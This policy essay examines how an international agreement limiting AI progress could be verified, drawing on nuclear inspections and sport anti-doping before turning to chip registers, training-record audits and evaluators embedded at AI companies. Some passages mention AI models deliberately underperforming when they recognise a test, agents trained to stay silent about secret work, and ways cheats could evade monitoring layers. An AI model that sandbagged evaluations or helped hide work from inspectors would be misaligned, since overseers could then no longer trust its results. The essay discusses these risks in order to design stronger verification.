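AI's physical inputs look somewhat like the weapons that states could count, so many proposals focus on monitoring chips and data centres. Its capability looks much more like biological weapons. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not what its computers are doing.

In the 1920s, governments found it hard to limit military aircraft because a factory that made commercial planes could soon switch to bombers. The United States ruled out limits because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended. Thorough inspections had worked when the victors of the First World War imposed them on Germany, but the victors would not accept them for themselves. In theory, the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made mechanised armies easy to detect but cost far too much. A rule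 that counted everything an AI company does would also make violations easy to detect but cost far too much.

Arms control agreements can cover some technologies that also have civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on how easily inspectors can tell civilian from military uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. When the uses are harder to tell apart, inspectors must look more closely, and when the technology is more deeply embedded, they will see more unrelated secrets. Advanced AI presents both problems, since the same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a power grid.

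### The case for optimism

Baker reads the nuclear record more hopefully. He compares checks on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Soviet arsenals and on nuclear tests. In each of these three areas, the strongest system in wide use has no known major failure, and it detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The failures occurred in earlier, weaker systems. He concludes that "with certain preparations", the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

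Nearly all governments disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear bases were. He cites this precedent to answer the likely objection that governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are. He also estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Preparing for inspections requires ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and a limited inspection system that governments can expand when they have the political will.

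This is a good argument for starting early, but it has two weaknesses. First, "no known failure" excludes violations that nobody has discovered, and few attempts are known. Researchers judging the Soviet biological programme in 1978 would also have found a clean record. Second, Baker was considering rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. Such rules are easier to check than parity in capability, and Baker noted that a compute threshold would need updating as algorithms improved.

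A more recent paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is less optimistic about inspecting the AI itself. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an agreed standard. No equivalent measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can examine some of a model's internal workings, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts everywhere to accept.

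The two positions are compatible, because Baker would have inspectors check the hardware, while the later paper is about judging the systems that run on it, and a parity agreement needs both. Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete verification system depends on having time to improve it. Nuclear inspectors had been checking countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for about 25 years before the Additional Protocol, and it took the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to persuade governments to strengthen the rules.

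## What anti-doping shows about catching determined cheats

Drug testers in sport have to watch many thousands of competitors, while arms inspectors watch a few governments. The competitors know roughly what the tests look for and can pay doctors to help them pass. A parity agreement among many developers would face similar conditions, so anti-doping is a second test of the fourth premise.

### Failed tests and actual use

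The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for most international sport and publishes test results from around the world. In 2024, the latest year with figures, 0.78% of samples failed, according to the *Activity Report* (2026) of the French anti-doping agency, AFLD. The year before, 0.80% of 288,865 samples failed, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Some of these athletes were innocent because they had permission to take a medicine or ate contaminated food. The rate varies by country. India's agency found 260 positives in 7,113 samples in 2024, or about 3.7%, according to Reuters' *WADA flags India as world’s leading sports drug offender again* (2025).

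Surveys suggest that far more athletes dope than tests catch. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Athletes may lie even on an anonymous form, so the survey hid which of two questions each athlete was answering, and no single answer could show that an athlete had doped. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person's birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months.

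Nobody else could tell which question an athlete was answering, so a "yes" incriminated no one. But the researchers knew that about a third of the athletes would get the birthday question and that half of those would say yes:

share saying yes = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × share who doped)

If 46% of athletes say yes, about 44% have doped. Ulrich and colleagues estimated past-year doping at 43.6% at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. The University of Tübingen reported that only 0.5% and 3.6% of biological tests at those events were positive.

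*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) gives much lower estimates of 21.2% and 10.6%. These came from a second survey at the same events, although other writers have called the work a re-analysis. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that the higher estimate must be closer to the truth, and point out that most similar surveys put doping between 0 and 25%.

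The original team replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that the second method had also put dietary supplement use at the Pan-Arab Games at 8.6%, while other studies of elite athletes find about 70%. Athletes had to count the true statements in their heads, and those who lost track probably reported too few. When the team allowed for undercounting, the same answers fit doping rates of at least 36.7% and 39.9%. They added that most of the other surveys covered regional or national events, where athletes have less to gain from doping.

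Careless answers could also have distorted the first survey. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, note that if everyone answered at random, the estimate would approach 50%. But random answers seem unlikely to explain the high figures. If the true rate at the World Championships had been 21.2%, about 78% of the athletes would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 43.6%. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%, and random answers can't push an estimate above 50%, although a habit of pressing "yes" could. The true rates remain uncertain, but even the lowest estimate for each event is several times the share of failed tests.

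For sport more broadly, Sagoe and colleagues combined 34 studies and estimate that 14.1% of competitive athletes in mixed-sport samples had doped in the past year (95% interval 8.9% to 21.1%). If the same share of the athletes WADA tests had doped, and every failed sample came from a real cheat, a test would catch a doper about 5.5% of the time (0.78% ÷ 14.1%). This is only a rough guide, because someone who doped during the year might have been clean on the day of the test.

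### Why users pass

Many drugs leave the body quickly. Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. The extra cells last for weeks, but a small dose of EPO injected into a vein may be undetectable after about half a day. Testers normally leave athletes alone at night, so a dose taken late in the evening can be undetectable by morning. In July 2026, testers at the Tour de France woke two leading riders at 2 and 5 a.m., as Pugmire (2026) reports in *Agency carrying out early-morning doping tests on the Tour*. The riders' association replied that anti-doping work should respect "fundamental rights", according to BikeRadar's *UCI defends nighttime anti-doping tests at Tour de France* (2026).

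EPO and testosterone are also hard to detect because the body makes its own. To test for testosterone, laboratories compare its level in urine with that of a related substance, epitestosterone. Most men have a ratio of around 1, and a ratio above 4 leads to further tests. People with a common genetic variant excrete very little testosterone, so they start with a much lower ratio. In a Swedish experiment from 2008, about 40% of men with two copies of the variant stayed below 4 after a large testosterone injection.

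Lowering the threshold for a failed test would catch more users but also lead to more false accusations. WADA's 2024 report covered about 298,000 samples, based on the 3.2% increase reported by Athletics Illustrated. If one clean sample in 1,000 wrongly failed, there would be nearly 300 false accusations a year, compared with about 2,300 failures of all kinds. A false accusation could end a career, so officials set thresholds high.

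Chemists can also make a drug that no laboratory is looking for. The designer steroid THG went undetected until 2003, when a coach anonymously sent American officials a used syringe. A laboratory in Los Angeles identified the residue and developed a test, which soon caught several well-known athletes. Their earlier samples had passed because laboratories were checking only for known compounds.

### How much repeated testing helps

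A weak test can become a strong one through repetition. If each test has a 5% chance of catching a user, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one failure in ten tests is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

An athlete's test results are probably not independent of each other, because an athlete who has found a way to beat the test will use it again. The table shows the share of drug users caught when the average chance of detection per test stays at 5% but is distributed differently among users.

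| Number of tests | Every user has a 5% chance each time | Half have a 10% chance, half always evade | 5% always fail, 95% always evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

Results from a single round of tests can't tell these three cases apart. In the middle case, repeated testing also raises the perfect evaders' share of uncaught users, from half at the start to about three-quarters after ten tests. A falling failure rate is therefore ambiguous. In weightlifting, failures fell from 28 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, according to the sport's international federation (IWF, 2026). That may well reflect less doping, but the figures would look the same if the remaining cheats had become more skilful.

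Testing can still discourage people it doesn't catch. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no more doping in sports that officials consider high-risk than in the others. One possible reason is that athletes in those sports face more tests and must name an hour of each day when testers can find them.

### Cycling's cap on red blood cells

By the mid-1990s EPO had spread through professional cycling, and laboratories had no test for it. In 1997 the sport's governing body, the UCI, began measuring its effect instead. Red cells normally make up about 45% of a man's blood by volume, and some riders had raised theirs to around 60%, which thickens the blood and can cause clots. Under the new rule, a man with more than 50% could not race for two weeks. Officially this was a health measure, not a punishment. It was a true cap because it applied to everyone, regardless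 of how a rider had reached the level.

Riders treated 50% as a target. Teams bought small centrifuges so they could check riders' blood themselves and adjust doses to stay just below the limit. A rider who was too high could dilute his blood with a saline infusion shortly before a test. Lance Armstrong's former teammate Jonathan Vaughters later testified that at the 1998 World Championships, a team doctor hid a litre of saline under his raincoat, smuggled it past an official and gave it to Armstrong. Some riders still failed the test, including Marco Pantani, who was about to win the 1999 Giro d'Italia when a reading of 52% put him out of the race with two days left.

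The cap also helped some riders more than others. A rider whose natural level was 41% could increase his concentration of red cells by 22% before reaching the limit, while one at 48% could add only 4%. Concentration was an imperfect proxy too, since endurance depends more on total haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. A rider who increased both his red cells and the fluid around them could carry more oxygen at the same reading.

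Even so, the rule probably helped, because it made levels of 60% very hard to sustain during a race and took minutes to apply, without any need to prove what a rider had taken. That is a partial success if the main aim is to prevent a runaway leader, but the rule failed to produce equality, because the advantage passed to riders who had the best doctors and whose natural levels were furthest below the limit.

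### Comparing athletes with their own past

The Athlete Biological Passport, which *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* dates to 2009, replaces one limit for everyone with a separate range for each athlete. Testers take blood several times a year and record, among other things, the concentration of haemoglobin and the percentage of red cells that are newly made. One measure combines the two:

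score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(percentage of new red cells)

The score rises when an athlete has plenty of red cells but is making few new ones, which happens after a transfusion or when someone stops taking EPO. Suppose an athlete usually has 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood and 1% new red cells, which gives a score of 90. If the next sample has 165 grams and 0.4%, the score is about 127. A haemoglobin level of 165 is normal for a man, but such a large change in one person looks odd.

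The software first bases an athlete's expected range on the general population, then narrows it as samples accumulate. Experts review unusual results and have to rule out explanations such as illness or training at altitude. The passport can therefore catch someone whose urine contains no trace of a drug. One estimate from passport data, cited by Ulrich and colleagues, put blood doping at about 14% of athletes on average, which also supports the view that ordinary tests miss most users.

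Doping athletes then had to keep their readings steady. In a 2011 experiment by the Australian scientist Michael Ashenden and colleagues, ten volunteers took frequent small doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, roughly the effect of two bags of transfused blood, but the passport software flagged none of them. An athlete who dopes from the first sample onwards might also establish a false baseline that makes later samples look normal. But small, steady doses bring a smaller advantage than the large doses of the 1990s. Like the 50% rule, the passport seems better at limiting how much athletes dope than at stopping them.

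### Testing old samples again

Officials freeze samples from major events because a sample that passes today can fail a better test later. The Star (2024) reports that the International Testing Agency, which runs testing for the Olympics and many federations, will keep samples from the 2024 Paris Games for up to ten years.

The 2012 London Games show how much difference later retesting can make. Testers reported only about nine cases around the time of the Games. Officials later retested some 2,700 of the roughly 5,000 samples. By the time the programme ended in 2022, they had found 73 more violations and withdrawn 31 medals. In one men's weightlifting class, the medals eventually went to the lifters who had finished fifth, eighth and ninth.

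Many of these athletes had taken old steroids, such as turinabol, expecting the drugs to leave their bodies before they were tested. Chemists had since found breakdown products that stay in urine for much longer. Grigory Rodchenkov, the head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, helped publish the new method for detecting turinabol while he was helping Russian athletes avoid detection.

Retesting makes it harder to rely on a trick that works today, because a cheat also has to beat every test invented over the next decade. But the penalty comes years later. Officials could reassign the medals, but they couldn't give the rightful winners their moment on the podium or the sponsorship they would have earned.

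### Witnesses and investigators

Insiders exposed the two best-known doping schemes after laboratory tests had failed to. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times between 1999 and 2005 and never served a ban for a failed test. The case against him advanced in 2010, when a former teammate, Floyd Landis, described the team's doping to officials. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency published sworn evidence from 26 people, including 11 former teammates. Several riders who cooperated received six-month bans instead of the usual two years. Armstrong lost all seven titles that year, 13 years after winning the first.

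In Russia, the people responsible for catching cheats were protecting them. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for the national anti-doping agency, began writing to WADA about it in 2010. Little happened until he and his wife Yuliya, a runner who had doped, told their story on German television in December 2014. Rodchenkov left Russia and spoke publicly in 2016. WADA then asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate.

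McLaren's two reports, from July and December 2016, concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had benefited from the cover-up. When the Moscow laboratory found a positive sample, it told the sports ministry, which decided whether to protect the athlete. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, which had international observers, laboratory staff passed samples through a hole in the wall at night. Security officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the staff replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had given months earlier.

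Physical evidence supported Rodchenkov's account, which might not have persuaded anyone on its own because he had run much of the scheme. McLaren's experts found scratches inside the bottle caps and samples with more salt than a human body could produce. Proving individual guilt was harder, and in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes accused over Sochi because the evidence against each of them was insufficient.

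Stored records helped only because there was more than one copy. Russia gave WADA the Moscow laboratory's data in January 2019, but someone had deleted or altered parts of it first. WADA discovered this by comparing the files with an earlier copy from a whistleblower.

Tips also make ordinary testing more productive. In 2025 the AFLD found 92 failures among 11,159 routine samples, or 0.82%. The 47 testing assignments it ran in response to tips produced six failures and five other violations, such as refusing a test. An assignment can include several samples, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Suspicion isn't proof, though, and of 532 possible violations that the International Testing Agency examined in 2024, 181 did not lead to a prosecution, according to FrancsJeux (2025).

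The Russian case also made officials more careful about who controls the tests. In June 2026 a WADA working group recommended that the host country's agency stop choosing which athletes to test at major events and stop managing the results (Xinhua, 2026, *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events*). Money can threaten independence too. The US government has left $11.4 million in WADA dues unpaid since 2023, and WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*).

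### Permitting drugs up to a limit

In 2004 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Bennett Foddy and the researcher Matthew Clayton argued in the *British Journal of Sports Medicine* that sport should stop trying to ban performance-enhancing drugs. They proposed that officials test athletes' health instead, and allow any drug that is safe enough at the dose taken. Under their proposal, a cyclist could raise his red cells to 50% of his blood volume with EPO, by sleeping in a low-oxygen tent or by training at altitude, since the effect on his blood is much the same.

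They also think this would be fairer. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won three Olympic gold medals in the 1960s, had a rare mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than other people. Under present rules, a rival could not use EPO to catch up. Legal drugs would help people with less fortunate genes, and athletes could take them openly under a doctor's care. Testers could concentrate on dangerous practices, which are often easier to measure than traces of a drug that has already left the body.

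Legalising doping within health limits would make many present offences legal and might reduce the harm that secret doping does, but officials would still have to police the limits. Once every rider had a haematocrit of 50%, a rider could gain an advantage by going to 52%, and would have the same reasons to hide it. Cycling's cap was very close to what Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton propose, and riders evaded it by diluting their blood with salt water. Officials would also have to set a safe dose for each new drug, including ones they hadn't heard of.

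Much of the proposal's appeal also comes from the belief that nearly everyone already dopes. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* says that promotional material for the Enhanced Games, a competition that allows such drugs, relies on the same belief, but finds that most athletes under WADA's rules probably don't dope. If most athletes are clean, permitting drugs would pressure them to start.

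### From athletes to AI agents

Evaluators of AI agents could have much better evidence than drug testers do. A developer can log everything an agent writes and does, and save a copy of the model at each stage of training. Evaluators could re-examine those records years later with new methods, as chemists did with the London samples. The Moscow database is a reason to have outsiders hold a second copy of the records from the start.

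Evaluators can also test one agent thousands of times, which no athlete would tolerate. But copies of a model behave similarly, so if one copy recognises a test and underperforms, the rest probably will too. A thousand runs of the same test might then be no better than one, as in the last column of the table. Different tests from evaluators who don't share their methods would be closer to independent.

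A passport for AI developers would be harder to design. A healthy adult's blood changes little from year to year, so a sudden change is suspicious. Developers, however, are expected to improve, and a legitimate discovery such as the reasoning models of 2024 can produce a jump that looks like cheating. Evaluators could track how a company's results relate to its computing power and staff, but they would have only a handful of developers from which to learn what is normal.

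Insiders who could expose cheating may also become scarcer. Armstrong needed teammates and doctors to dope, and the Russian scheme needed laboratory staff, officials and athletes. A secret training programme today would also need many people, any of whom could report it. As agents take over more of the research, fewer people will know what a company is doing. The agents might report a secret programme themselves, as Brin hopes, but only if their developer has not trained them to keep quiet.

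Timing is the biggest difference. The main results of the London retests began to arrive in 2016, four years after the Games. In the earlier speed-limit example, the cheat would be 4,096 times as capable as the others after four years. Real growth would probably hit some obstacle long before that, but the lead might be decisive within the first year or two. Athletes have reason to fear a retest in ten years because officials will still be able to take their medals away, but a developer that expects to be beyond anyone's control by then has no such reason.

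## Tools for checking AI developers and their systems

Inspectors have to establish that a developer's declared work is what the developer claims, and that the developer is not doing undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting each task in two. For declared work, inspectors would check how the developer produced a model and whether the model has the properties that the rules require. For undeclared work, they would look for unexplained activity in known data centres and for unreported chips.

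### Finding the chips

A chip register lists the owner of each advanced AI chip. The manufacturer records the serial number and the first buyer, and later owners report sales and losses. Inspectors then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers this workable because the most advanced chips all come from a few manufacturers. Registering older chips is harder because manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

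Location checks could show whether a registered chip has moved, but not what it is computing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer, so only a quick reply is good evidence. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had built optional software for this.

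Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, uses about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of the servers and cooling. A data centre with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and substation, and the owner has to buy transformers and a grid connection from suppliers who keep records.

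Power meters can also help to check a declared site. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did in a month, then compare that with the work the developer declared. Researchers still need better models of how much power a given job should use. At a site with 200,000 chips, a developer could hide the work of 10,000 within a 5% margin of error.

### Chips that keep a record

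Shavit's design would have chips store evidence of the training they had run. During training, a developer spreads a model's adjustable numbers, or weights, over many chips. At random moments, built-in software would briefly pause a chip, copy the weights it was holding and compute a hash of them. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. The developer would keep the weights, and an inspector who later examined the chip would read only the hashes and ask the developer to account for each one.

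Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. Shavit considers a training run of about 10^25 operations in a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finishing the run in 30 days would take about 1,270 chips. If each chip saved a hash every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would hold at least one from that month. A randomly chosen chip would therefore have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of revealing the run:

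chance of finding the run = 1 − (1 − 1/8,300)^(number of chips inspected)

For a 90% chance, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021.

These odds apply only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a hash taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. Inspectors might not find a run until 30 days after it ended. If the run took three months, the response lag would be at least four months. That is short enough for the bounded lead in the earlier speed-limit example, which allowed a little over six months, but far too long for a 10% tolerance, which allowed 17 days. Inspectors could catch a run earlier by setting a lower threshold and sampling continuously, but they would have to inspect more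 chips.

A determined owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. But most such tampering leaves damage that an inspector can see, so the scheme still needs in-person inspections. Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

Chips could also limit their own use, for example by running at full speed only with a licence that expires. Nvidia has already used built-in software to restrict cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down a rival, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

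### Re-running samples of a training run

A hash proves that a chip held certain weights. To learn how the developer produced them, an inspector needs the training record, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways to test whether such a record is genuine.

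Repeating every training run would take as much computing as all the developers had used between them. Inspectors can instead re-run a few segments. They load one checkpoint, train it on the data that supposedly came next and compare the result with the next checkpoint in the record:

error = (distance between the re-run and the recorded checkpoint) ÷ (average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint)

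Hardware introduces small random differences, so even an honest record will not match exactly, but the error should be small.

Another test needs less computation and covers every segment. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect gradually fades. Choi and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 and in models with 70 million and 1 billion weights, and the effect was clearer in the 1-billion-weight model than in the 70-million-weight one. If a developer did use some text in a segment, as it claims, the model's predictions of that text should improve at the next checkpoint.

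Inspectors can estimate how much of a segment of declared data a developer skipped. They measure how much the model's predictions improved on texts it never saw, and find the level that the 10% with the least improvement fall below. If the developer used all the data it declared, very few declared texts should fall below that level. If 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4 ÷ 10).

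These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for the original run. They catch large lies well, but would almost certainly miss a developer who changed only a few documents. Choi and colleagues also say their methods are not provably robust. Developers would have to commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the starting weights and data order, which would make it harder to invent a false training history that ends in the right model.

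A genuine record would also help with measurement, because inspectors could test the actual model rather than a weaker substitute. The model could still underperform on purpose. The largest frontier models are probably at least a thousand times the size of the largest in these experiments, and nobody has shown that the tests would work at that scale against a government trying to defeat them.

### Keeping the secrets

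Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector can see everything and will keep it confidential, but a rival is unlikely to accept that arrangement. Ideally, inspectors would learn only whether the developer had complied, which would remove the conflict between transparency and security.

In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that a certain computation produced a certain model without revealing either, but such proofs are currently far too slow for large models. A computer that both sides guard is more practical. Both sides would inspect its parts before sealing it. The developer would then load the model and training record, and the computer would compare them with the hashes from the chips, re-run some segments of the training, carry out the agreed tests and report only a pass or a fail. The parties would have to fix the questions beforehand, because an inspector who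 could ask unlimited questions could gradually extract the developer's secrets from the answers. Nobody has yet built such a computer to the standard rival states would need.

Baker and colleagues want states to combine several approaches, so that a cheat who beat one would still have to beat the others. They interviewed 18 experts and describe six layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
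|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their work for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common, but strong ones need new designs |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Researchers still have to design and test them |
| Power and other sensors | Readings show whether the declared work adds up | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
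| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through a protected channel | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Well-tried, but accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | In use already, but outsiders cannot easily check the results |

If each layer had only a 30% chance of revealing a breach in a year, and the chances were independent, all six together would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6). The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since a government running a secret project could intimidate its staff, mislead interviewers and interfere with sensors at the same time.

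The study's assessment of what states could eventually build is fairly optimistic. But it also finds that cheats could probably get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, so a treaty signed now would depend mostly on people rather than hardware. IFP, an American think tank, has urged the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

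### Inspectors inside the company

Hardware checks can't reveal what a company is planning or which results it is withholding. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step towards being able to verify any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.

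Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally. Many of these risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Early access would matter even more under a parity agreement, since a new model can speed up its developer's research months before anyone outside the company tries it.

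Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Inspectors checking a speed limit would need to report on those subjects, at least to the other parties.

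Even with close access to Anthropic, METR could estimate the company's research speed only roughly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, compute and unreleased models. The team estimated that the pace had doubled, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. If an agreement had allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it.

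Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also disagreed with the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

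Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company could not withdraw. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but Gyges seems right about authority, since Anthropic could end an inspection by refusing it, as Russia could under New START.

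Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

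OpenAI has given its evaluators less access. On 12 September Altman promised outsiders employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls this pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

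Each group has a limited subject. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

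The fourth group, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will have access to at least one internal model but cannot publish any results about it, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Under a parity agreement, that restriction would keep rivals from learning about the models that mattered most to them, unless the evaluators could report to them in confidence. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which can delay publication and so add to the response lag.

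### When the systems improve themselves

As algorithms improve, a breach requires less hardware. In Shavit's scheme, detecting a training run half the size takes roughly twice as many inspections. The table shows how his example would change if the compute needed for the same capability fell 2.5-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2.

| Years from the start | Chips needed for a month | Inspectors needed |
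|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 | 232 |
| 1 | 510 | 580 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,450 |
| 3 | 80 | 3,600 |

If automated research doubled the pace of this progress, the inspectorate would need about 9,000 people after only two years. Once 80 chips were enough, inspectors would also be checking many universities and small companies. Shavit hopes that the most dangerous runs will stay near the largest scale of their day, where they are easier to find. That may be true of new capabilities, but a fixed cap would keep forbidding the same capability as it became cheaper to reach.

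Improvements after pretraining are also harder to check because a complete record of reinforcement learning has to include the model's attempts at each task and the software environments in which it made them. Re-running a segment of the training means recreating those environments. Choi and colleagues tested their methods on simpler training that used a fixed collection of text.

An agent may also improve without training. It could keep notes on which methods worked, write itself better instructions or build a program that checks its answers. Its weights would not change, so the hashes on the chips would still match an approved model. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman told a conference in October that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Inspectors would therefore have to test the complete agent, with its tools and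 memory, which she says is still expensive. Embedded evaluators are the most likely to notice such a change, since they can watch how the company uses its agents. Chip counts still help a little, because running a thousand agents requires chips, however capable each agent is.

### How large a hidden project could be

No inspectorate for AI exists yet, so nobody can estimate from experience how often one would miss something. The physical limits are easier to estimate. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of that speed it would complete about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year.

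| Hidden chips | Power needed | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The largest of these projects would need as much electricity as a small city, so someone would probably notice it. The middle one would be much harder to spot because it would use only 0.1% of Shavit's ten million chips, and could go undetected even if a register correctly traced 99.9% of them. Yet it could do 10^26 operations in about ten months, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

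Comparing the hidden project with a single training run overstates the project's strength, because developers also need compute for experiments before the run. But a party that cheated would probably start from its own frontier model. If the forbidden improvement took 10^25 operations, the 10,000 chips could finish it in about a month. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so this one is near the lower limit.

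The people involved may be a bigger risk to the project than its electricity bill. Suppose that each of them independently has the same small chance of exposing it in a year:

| Staff who know | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |

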